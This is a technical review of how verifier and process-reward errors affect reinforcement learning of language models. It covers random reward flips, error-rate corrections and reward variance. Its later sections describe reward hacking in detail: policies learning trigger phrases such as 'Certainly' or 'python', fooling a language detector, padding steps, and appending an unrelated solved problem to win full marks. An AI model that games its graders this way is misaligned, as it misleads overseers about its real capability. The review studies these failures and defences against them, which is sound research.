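Some models learn well from very noisy rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 math problems, without a KL penalty. They picked a share of the questions at random and reversed the rewards of all four responses to each. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. With 50% reversed (J = 0), training failed.

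The result may depend as much on the model as on the noise. The same model peaked at 70.2% when the reward only counted phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answer. Much of its improvement therefore did not depend on learning which answers were right. Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant of noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of questions, although at J = 0.4 learning should only be slower. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability before training.

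El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They trained small models with Dr. GRPO, a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, flipping the reward of each response independently. The last column shows the effect of a correction for the known error rates:

| Model and test | FP, FN | J | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, grade-school problems | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
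| Qwen3-0.6B, grade-school problems | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school problems | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school problems | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, competition problems | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition problems | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

At the same J of 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27. The Llama model lost less here, so model family alone doesn't explain the difference. J predicts the direction of training much better than the size of the loss. The setup may also have contributed. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs did not clip the importance ratio, and that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

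### Flipping whole groups or single responses

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all responses to a question because they expected flips of single responses to do little harm. They argue that if a verifier rejects only some of the correct responses to a question, the rewards just become sparser. They don't account for the wrong responses that get rewarded. Under GRPO, flipping single responses appears to do more damage than reversing whole questions.

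Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, and each group had 16 responses. They flipped 10% of the test results in different patterns and recorded the best score on 90 held-out problems:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
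| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but both models show the same pattern.

GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so reversing every reward in the group from r to 1 − r changes the sign of each credit but not its size. If a group is reversed with probability f, the average credit is exactly (1 − 2f) times its value without errors. When all responses in a group are correct, their rewards are still equal after reversal, so every credit stays at zero.

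A single flipped reward creates differences in credit between responses that should be credited equally. Suppose all 8 responses in a group are correct and the verifier flips each reward with probability 10%. At least one flip occurs in 57% of such groups. If there is exactly one, that response gets a credit of −2.65 per token and the other seven get +0.38. These updates cancel on average but add noise. PPO lacks the protection that comparison within a group provides when all of a question's rewards are reversed. It compares each reward with a critic's prediction, so it penalizes all of the correct responses.

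With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the 0.890 it reached without flips at every tested rate up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to +1.8 points at the 20% rate. The best score was 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%. Even at 50%, the model improved on its initial score of 0.487, probably because a separate penalty for missing code blocks was never flipped.

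Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their results can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group, they decided at random whether to mark all correct answers wrong (false negatives) and, separately, whether to mark all wrong answers correct (false positives). If only one kind of error occurs, all rewards become equal and the group provides no learning signal. If both occur, all credits reverse. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of credits the same, apart from the effect of the format penalty.

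Natural errors probably fall between the two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a rule checker's failures were correlated at 0.53 across eight responses to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of this correlation.

### Correcting for known error rates

If FP and FN are known, a simple formula recovers the true reward on average:

corrected reward = (noisy reward − FP)/J

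For the judging model measured on MATH-500, a rewarded response gets (1 − 0.336)/0.502 = +1.32 and an unrewarded one gets −0.336/0.502 = −0.67. Correct responses, which the model rewards 83.8% of the time, then average exactly 1, and wrong ones average 0.

The correction removes bias but adds no information. Under Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean cancels the FP term, so the correction only multiplies every credit by 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so this factor is constant. The correction is then equivalent to a larger step on the reward with a relatively weaker KL penalty. This could explain why the corrected Llama-3.2-1B run at J = 0.7 beat training on clean rewards by 5 points, which removing noise alone shouldn't do. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that the correction acts as regularization. Retuning the learning rate and KL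 penalty on the noisy rewards would be a good test of the two explanations.

The correction has no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would be without errors. This changes how much each prompt counts. In a test with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, it raised accuracy from 75.7% to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% from clean rewards.

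In practice the error rates have to be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, altered half of the correct answers to make wrong ones, and counted a reward model's mistakes. With 747 examples of each kind, their upper bound on the error in J is 0.11, about a fifth of J's value for the reward models they tested. Altered answers may also be easier or harder to catch than the policy's own mistakes. With Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2 to 7 points on grade-school math and 0.1 to 1.5 points on code.

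Cai and colleagues' alternative, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small verifier model. With real verifiers, the gains over the uncorrected rule reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, repairs the errors more directly by rechecking every rejected answer. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%.

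Corrections of this kind assume that the chance of a reward error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Wrong reference answers break this assumption, especially when they match mistakes that the policy tends to make. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' correction failed on such labels even when given the true error rates. The investment firm Bridgewater removed the 16% of supposedly wrong reference answers that were actually right, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on the rest. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 9% lower than with clean data, and worse than with a reward for correct formatting alone. There is no evidence that either correction works for errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

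### When an accurate reward teaches slowly

A reward can also be too uniform to provide much training signal, even if it never ranks a worse response above a better one. The accuracy of a learned reward model is usually the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, so a model that scores a good response 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 is counted as correct on that pair even though it barely distinguishes them.

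Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward varies little over the responses that the policy is likely to write. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that trains one policy quickly may train another slowly.

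They tested this on general instructions, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on several versions of the reward, all on the same scale. One version ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on reward models that ranked just 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of these less accurate models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the true reward can stop rising earlier under an inaccurate reward model, and may fall.

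The training method in this experiment did not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, so it would undo a uniform shrinking of the scores but also magnify any small errors in them.

Higher reward variance helps only if it reflects real differences between responses. When a policy succeeds 10% of the time, the judging model measured on MATH-500 raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.24. The advantage gap nevertheless falls to less than a third of its value under error-free rewards, because most of the variance comes from wrong responses that the judge accepts.

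## Errors the policy can learn to exploit

Many reward errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn to exploit. For example, a checker may accept any number close to the right answer, or a judging model may approve responses that merely sound confident. Random errors follow no pattern, so a policy can't learn to produce or avoid them.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as systematic if it depends on the prompt or on some property of the response besides correctness. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted every response that contained the word "python". An instruction-tuned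 model that never wrote the word learned about as well as it did with a perfect verifier.

J predicts the direction of training under random errors, but it can't predict the effect of errors that the policy can learn to exploit. J is an average over the responses that the policy currently writes, and training makes the policy more likely to write responses that the verifier rewards, including wrong ones.

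### How a rare false positive spreads

Suppose 99% of a policy's responses to a problem are honest attempts, and 40% of these are correct. The other 1% are always wrong but contain a phrase that makes the verifier accept them. The verifier makes no other mistakes, so it accepts only 1.7% of all wrong responses, and J is 0.98.

The mean reward is 0.406 and the standard deviation is 0.491. Under GRPO, a response with the phrase gets a credit of (1 − 0.406)/0.491 = +1.21 per token, while honest attempts average −0.01. Rad and colleagues compare this to natural selection, in which any type that does better than the average becomes more common. If honest attempts stay at 40% accuracy, the phrase takes over:

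| Share of responses with the phrase | Mean reward | True accuracy | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.41 | 40% | 2% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 36% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 20% | 63% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 4% | 94% | 0.06 |

A rare trigger phrase spreads slowly at first because few samples contain it. The equation that Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO implies that the phrase's share of samples takes about seven times as long to rise from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. Honest attempts may improve in the meantime, and the phrase's advantage over them shrinks as their accuracy approaches 100%. The outcome depends on whether the phrase spreads faster than honest attempts improve.

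The reward itself doesn't favor correct responses over wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study what decides between them. In their simplest example, a policy chooses among a correct response with probability G, an accepted wrong one with probability H, and a rejected one. The log-odds of the accepted wrong response against the correct one then change at the rate

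(1 − G − H)(H − G)

Whichever of the two is more common at the start becomes even more common during training. A neural network may not follow this rule exactly, but the starting mix also mattered in the simulations. Accuracy rose when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

Moya and colleagues also trained a half-billion-parameter language model to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong elsewhere. The model had first learned from equal numbers of correct responses and wrong ones that the verifier accepted. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

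### Planting triggers in a verifier

Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact checker to which they added one kind of error at a time. Both models started at around 20% accuracy. After training, they scored as follows on new questions:

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | OLMo3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
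| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the formatting mark that triggered them. Systematic false positives did far more damage than random ones, though how much depended on the trigger. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models put the word before mostly correct reasoning. Accuracy then stopped improving because almost every response earned a reward, which left too little difference between rewards for GRPO to learn from. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote code that they couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number as the answer.

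To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, the researchers used about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Before training, they measured how often the model wrote each phrase and the phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of responses containing it when the exact checker assigns the rewards. Four examples show the pattern:

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
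|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases associated with wrong answers caused collapse. Under the first trigger, for example, the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers mostly disappeared, probably because learning to solve the problems also suppressed habits associated with wrong answers.

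Gupta and Joshi say in summary that the damage follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage. The paper gives no such formula, and the four examples don't fit one. The product is slightly negative for "let me verify" and positive for "to the result", yet the first trigger did much less harm.

The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger, and training was close to normal. Comparing rewards with the mean may explain why. A wrong response that is rewarded half the time is above average while the policy solves 20% of problems, but falls below average once the policy solves more than half, which never happens with a trigger that always works.

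In two further experiments, J was a poor guide to how training would turn out. The researchers changed the checker that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. This removed some false positives and added none, so J rose, but the models ended up less accurate. They also made a checker reject every correct answer written in English, which put J close to zero at the start. Training was slow at first but recovered as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the language detector.

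### Collapse under judging models

Judging models have triggers that no researcher planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same short phrase, which the judge accepted even though it contained no solution. Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on MATH problems with ten random seeds, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly onto outputs with no content. The behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their seeds, so whether a policy finds a trigger appears to depend partly on chance.

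A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't show whether a policy can learn to exploit the judge. Huang and colleagues found that model-based judges were more accurate than rule-based checkers on such a set but easier to exploit. With one judge that writes out its verdicts, the reward diverged from true accuracy near step 450 of training. The policy did not exploit another type of judge, which only classifies responses.

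In the experiments of Li, Wu and Liu, retraining judges on known triggers prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found other triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Models can also exploit rule-based checkers. Helff and colleagues used logic puzzles in which a model should infer a general rule from labeled examples, but the checker tested only whether the model's answer gave the right labels. Some models learned to list each example's label instead of finding a rule.

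### Systematic errors with milder effects

Some systematic errors give the policy no single behavior to exploit across many problems. If a reference answer is wrong, the policy can earn a reward by giving that answer, but the same answer doesn't help on other problems. As the share of wrong references in training grows, accuracy falls steadily but doesn't suddenly collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang measured an average drop of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

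Unit tests that miss bugs can also reward incorrect code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained one version of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks with the original tests, about three per task, and another with about a hundred newer tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on held-out tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to +0.7.

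Wrong programs that passed the original tests did not become more common over 400 training steps, or when training continued to 800. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. In the largest group of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no common pattern to reinforce. Checking 16 sampled solutions per task before training also predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong code. These results come from small models and short programs, and a more capable model might find a general way to pass weak tests.

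An error can also be hard to exploit because its trigger is hard to control. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and the effect was mostly slower training.

### Why error rates change during training

The false-positive rate depends on which wrong responses the policy writes, so it can change even if the verifier stays the same. With the checker that accepted approximate answers, the rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, as the models learned to give answers that were close but wrong. The false-negative rate can fall during training, as it did when the models stopped answering in English.

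A stronger policy may also make mistakes that are harder to recognize. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Zhou and colleagues in which the share of wrong responses a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. The test compared different models rather than following one through training. In a study of medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues followed a policy as it trained against a weak judge that scored responses on a list of criteria. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

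Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible to detect the problem from training records alone. Suppose the verifier accepts responses A and B, but only one is correct. Training uses the rewards and not actual correctness, so it produces the same records whichever response is correct. Telling the two cases apart requires other information, such as knowledge of the task or an independent check of some responses.

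Independent checks of accepted responses can work well. In the digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues used them to identify wrong responses and added a correction that makes those responses less likely. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. Exploitation may be harder to stop with a perfect verifier that is available only occasionally. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues found that using such a verifier every 10 steps delayed improvement where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps.

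### Does better credit speed up exploitation?

Dividing the reward more accurately among tokens doesn't correct a false positive, because a token's advantage measures its effect on the verifier's reward. Suppose the phrase from the earlier example opens a response and raises the chance of acceptance from about 40% to 100%. Its advantage is about +0.6. Every later token has an advantage of zero, whether it introduces an arithmetic mistake or a good idea, because nothing the policy writes after the phrase can change the verifier's decision.

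Uniform credit gives about +0.6 to every token of the response, even irrelevant filler, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. This credit averages out for filler, which varies from response to response, but accumulates for the phrase, which appears in every falsely rewarded response.

More precise credit gives the same average update with less noise, so in theory the policy should find the phrase in fewer samples. But it should also learn to solve the problems faster, which reduces the advantage of using the phrase. Precise credit may even help more with solving the problems than with finding the phrase, because the same phrase works on every problem and is easy to find with uniform credit, while a key mathematical step may appear in only a few solutions.

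Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, provide indirect evidence. They trained models on several rewards at once and assigned each reward's credit to the tokens it concerned. To find these tokens, they showed the model what each verifier checks, such as the required format, and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. On database queries, instruction following and tool calls, training converged faster than with uniform credit. The database-query rewards included one for correct format, which resembles a trigger because a few fixed tokens earn it on every prompt. But these rewards were legitimate, and the method used information about the verifier that most credit-assignment methods don't have.

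*VeriGate* (2026) argues that finer credit can make one kind of exploitation harder when individual steps are scored. If a writing style raises the score of nearly every step by the same amount, subtracting the average score removes the gain. This wouldn't stop a trigger that affects only the final verdict. To test the effect of finer credit directly, researchers could plant a known trigger in a verifier, train the same policy with uniform and with finer credit, and compare how quickly trigger use and true accuracy rise.

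## When step scores are wrong

A verifier scores each response once, but a process reward model scores every step, so it can make up to 100 errors on a 100-step response. A policy trained on these scores can learn to exploit the errors, much as it can exploit errors in an outcome reward.

### Where the errors come from

Many process reward models learn from sampled continuations, often under the rule that one success is enough to label a step as correct. If each of K continuations succeeds with probability q, the chance of a positive label is

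1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

With K = 8 sampled completions, a step gets a positive label 57% of the time if each completion has a q = 0.1 chance of success, and 94% of the time if q = 0.3, whether or not the step is correct. A wrong step that the model repairs 30% of the time therefore nearly always gets a positive label, while a correct step that leads to success only 10% of the time gets a negative label in 43% of cases. The labels are also crude estimates of value, because a step with a 30% chance of success usually gets the same label as one that is certain to succeed.

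Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give an example of each error. A model they trained on such labels gave 89 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. It gave only 40 to a correct conversion of 212 from base 3 to decimal 23. They also found that continuation labels agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. Agreement was no better when a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations (63%) than when a 1.5-billion-parameter math model did (66%). One likely reason is that a stronger model corrects more of the mistakes in the steps it continues from.

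Human-labeled data causes a different problem because most of its steps are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in the data from Lightman and colleagues are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake, so a model trained to label each step separately can do fairly well by labeling most steps correct. On PRMBench, the widely used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B was stricter, accepting only 52% of correct steps and 26% of wrong ones. Some of the human labels are also wrong, about 20% according to a figure that Gupta and Joshi cite.

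Scores can also depend on whether a step looks like good reasoning. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, altered solutions or their questions and measured the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
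| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing had little effect on either model's scores, as it should, but a well-written solution kept much of its score even when the question was replaced with an unrelated one. The paper's text describes Skywork as better at detecting a substituted question, although these averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

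### How the errors add up

Suppose training adds up the scores of a response with T steps. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in the total has a standard deviation of σ√T. If each score is too high by a constant b, the total is too high by bT. With 100 steps, σ = 0.2 and b = 0.02, the two are equal:

independent errors: 0.2 × √100 = 2.0

constant bias: 0.02 × 100 = 2.0

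A correct answer earns only 1, so either error is twice as large as the reward for solving the problem.

Independent errors mostly add noise. If a correct and a wrong response each have 100 steps and otherwise equal scores, and the errors are normally distributed, the correct one gets the higher total only 64% of the time. A constant bias cancels when GRPO compares responses with the same number of steps. When the numbers differ, the bias rewards extra steps, and 50 unnecessary steps add as much reward as a correct answer.

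A policy can exploit even independent errors, because a fixed scoring model gives the same text the same score every time. Suppose the policy can word each step in four equivalent ways, and their scores differ only by errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the four scores is on average about 0.2 too high. A policy that learns to pick that wording adds about 20 to its total score over 100 steps, unless the scores reach an upper limit.

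Rewarding the change in score at each step, as potential-based shaping does, prevents this build-up. If eₖ is the error in the score after step k, the error in that step's reward is eₖ − eₖ₋₁. Over the whole response, these errors add up to the last score's error minus the first's, and a constant bias cancels. But each reward now contains two score errors, so the standard deviation of its error rises from 0.2 to 0.28. The advantages it should measure are much smaller. Their squares add up to at most 0.25 on average, so over 100 steps their typical size is at most 0.05.

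Taking the lowest score, as PURE does, or multiplying the scores creates the opposite preference, for fewer steps, because every extra step is another chance of a low score. With the same independent errors, the lowest of 10 otherwise equal scores is too low by 0.31 on average, and the lowest of 100 by 0.50. The product of 10 scores of 0.95 is 0.60, and the product of 20 is 0.36.

### Too many steps, or only one

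Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed both preferences in training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter math model on 17,000 problems. Their process reward model checked each step in writing and then gave a verdict of 1 or 0 on the whole solution. In one version, the reward was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × verdict

The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. At training step 80, it took 19 reasoning steps to find the sum of all bases b > 9 for which 17_b divides 97_b. By training step 270, it took 39 to reach the same answer, and several of them only explained the notation or restated the question.

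Under this formula, doubling the length of a solution with one wrong step raises its share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But when every response in a group gets the same verdict, rewards differ only through the share of correct steps, and GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation. If half the responses are the shorter version and half the longer, their credits are −1 and +1, as large as if half had failed.

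Another version of the reward had the opposite effect, and the policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step. This version gave each step +1/n if correct and −1/n if wrong, where n is the number of steps in the solution. It then standardized these rewards over all the steps in the group and, for each step, added up the standardized rewards from that step to the end of the solution.

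Subtracting the average reward at every step causes this problem. Dividing by n alone wouldn't, because n correct steps always receive a total of 1. Suppose 15 solutions have 20 correct steps each and a sixteenth has the same content in one step. The average reward per step is 16/301 = 0.053 and the standard deviation is 0.055. The single step gets a credit of +17.3, while the first step of each longer solution gets −1.2. Rahman and colleagues gave this credit a weight of 0.2 alongside the credit from the verdict, but the difference is still large, and it arises even though the process reward model scored every step correctly.

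The policy also learned to exploit the verdict itself. After failing a problem, it appended an unrelated one that it could solve, such as multiplying a matrix by −1/2, and the process reward model gave the whole response full marks. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Accepting only responses that ended after a single answer prevented this.

### High scores without correct answers

In *VeriGate*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B supplied the outcome reward, which was the product of its step scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 31.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while the same model trained on a verifier's reward scored 71.1%. Wrong responses with high scores tended to have more words and steps than those with low scores. The scorer's bias toward long, structured text was apparently strong enough to outweigh the product's penalty on extra steps.

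The gap almost disappeared for a 7-billion-parameter policy, which scored 92.0% with step scores and 92.3% with the verifier. Size may not be the reason, because the larger model was also trained differently. Training updated only a small set of added parameters, which limits how much the model can change, and allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512.

Tiwari and colleagues tried to measure how much of a rise in reward came from style. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. The only reward was the score a small Skywork model gave to the last step of each solution. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

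They then tested the policy on the 2025 AIME. Training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing the trained policy's responses lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions hardly changed their scores, so training had probably led the policy to unusual wordings that the scorer overrated. The remaining 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy stayed close to zero. These problems may also have been too hard for such a small model to learn from under any reward.

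When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored the steps and the reward was the lowest step score, the policy eventually wrote only one sentence, a statement that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mistake, so it received a reward of 1.0, and accuracy fell to 0%.

### Penalties on the number of steps

The most direct remedy for step inflation is to subtract a fixed penalty from each step's score. If every score is too high by 0.02, a penalty of 0.02 per step cancels the bias. A penalty of 0.05 would leave each score too low by 0.03 and push the policy toward leaving out steps it needs. The right penalty also changes if training changes the kinds of steps the policy writes. Preventing a collapse to a single step instead requires a penalty for having too few steps.

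Rahman and colleagues report step inflation and collapse in runs without step penalties, so their evidence concerns errors that depend on the number of steps. They don't give a formula for the penalties. A penalty on step count can't correct a preference for certain wordings, since the policy can change its wording without adding a step.

### Using step scores only when the verifier can't help

*VeriGate* uses step scores only when the verifier marks every response in a group wrong. If a group contains both correct and wrong responses, training uses ordinary GRPO. Step scores are also left out when every response is correct. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 46% of the prompts from MATH, so the step scores were still used often.

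When they are in use, the credit of step j is

(cⱼ − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c)

where cⱼ is the sum of the scores from step j to the end of the response, and the mean and standard deviation cover all steps in the group. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
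| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| Sums of later scores, without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| Each step's own score, with the gate | 70.9% | 38.4% | 21.7% |
| Full method | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

The gate prevented nearly all the damage from the product of scores, which makes it the best-supported repair for exploitation during training. Evidence that the method improves on GRPO is weaker. The paper reports an average gain of about 20%, but this averages relative gains. The average score over six benchmarks rose by 3 percentage points, and more than two-thirds of that came from AMC, a small competition set. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, did better on MATH-500, at 44.4%.

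Subtracting the average, the paper's defense against uniform errors, works only if the error is the same in every sum cⱼ. A constant error in the step scores changes the sums by different amounts. If each score is 0.02 too high, the sum is 0.40 too high at the first of 20 steps and 0.02 too high at the last. Even accurate scores can favor longer responses under this rule. If a group contains two failed responses, one with six steps scored 0.8 each and the other with three steps scored 0.9 each, the first step gets a credit of +1.8 in the longer response and +0.2 in the shorter one. Crediting each step only with its own score would avoid this, but that version did slightly worse in the experiments.

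Flawed scores can still be better than no signal. When the researchers trained the small model only on 2,969 MATH problems that it still failed after a first round of GRPO, its accuracy on GSM8K was 49.4% with the verifier alone, 64.5% with the product of scores and 68.0% with the full method. In another comparison, the policies trained with the product and the full method were each right less than 2% of the time. Their responses scored 0.51 and 0.20, respectively, on the process reward model used in training, but 0.03 and 0.14 on a different one, Math-Shepherd. Scoring responses with a second model is therefore a useful way to check whether a policy is exploiting its training scorer, even when few answers are correct.

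Rahman and colleagues tried a related gate that works on individual steps. In accepted solutions, only steps marked correct keep their positive credit, and in rejected solutions, only steps marked wrong keep their negative credit. This gave the best average accuracy on MATH-500 and two AIME exams, at 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for using the verdict alone. But without a step penalty, solutions kept getting longer, and the process reward model found few of the mistakes in them. If it marks no steps wrong in a rejected solution, the gate gives that solution no negative credit.

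### Cleaning the labels

Xie and colleagues repair continuation labels in two stages. In the first, a language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step. This check targets wrong steps with positive labels, but it misses mistakes that the continuation works around without mentioning them.

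The second stage targets the remaining errors, especially correct steps with negative labels. The researchers train a process reward model on the labels. If the model's score for a step differs from the label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score, then retrain the model. For example, with a threshold of 0.3, a label of 0 becomes 0.9 if the model gives the step 0.9. They repeated this with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The method relies on the model being right more often than the labels when the two differ by more than the threshold. If the model has learned a systematic error, this stage could spread it to labels that were correct.

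On ProcessBench, the score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. When the models chose the best of eight solutions, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%. A majority vote over the eight answers reached 75.8%. Xie and colleagues did not use the step scores in reinforcement learning, so we don't know whether cleaner labels make the scores harder to exploit.

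Rahman and colleagues label steps with a 32-billion-parameter model instead of continuations. The model checks each solution 16 times, and the majority decides the label of each step. On 788 steps that the researchers labeled themselves, a single check matched their labels 76% of the time, and the vote matched them 89% of the time. If the 16 checks made independent mistakes at the same rate on every step, the vote would be right about 99% of the time. Most of the remaining errors are therefore probably mistakes that the model repeats, which more votes can't remove.

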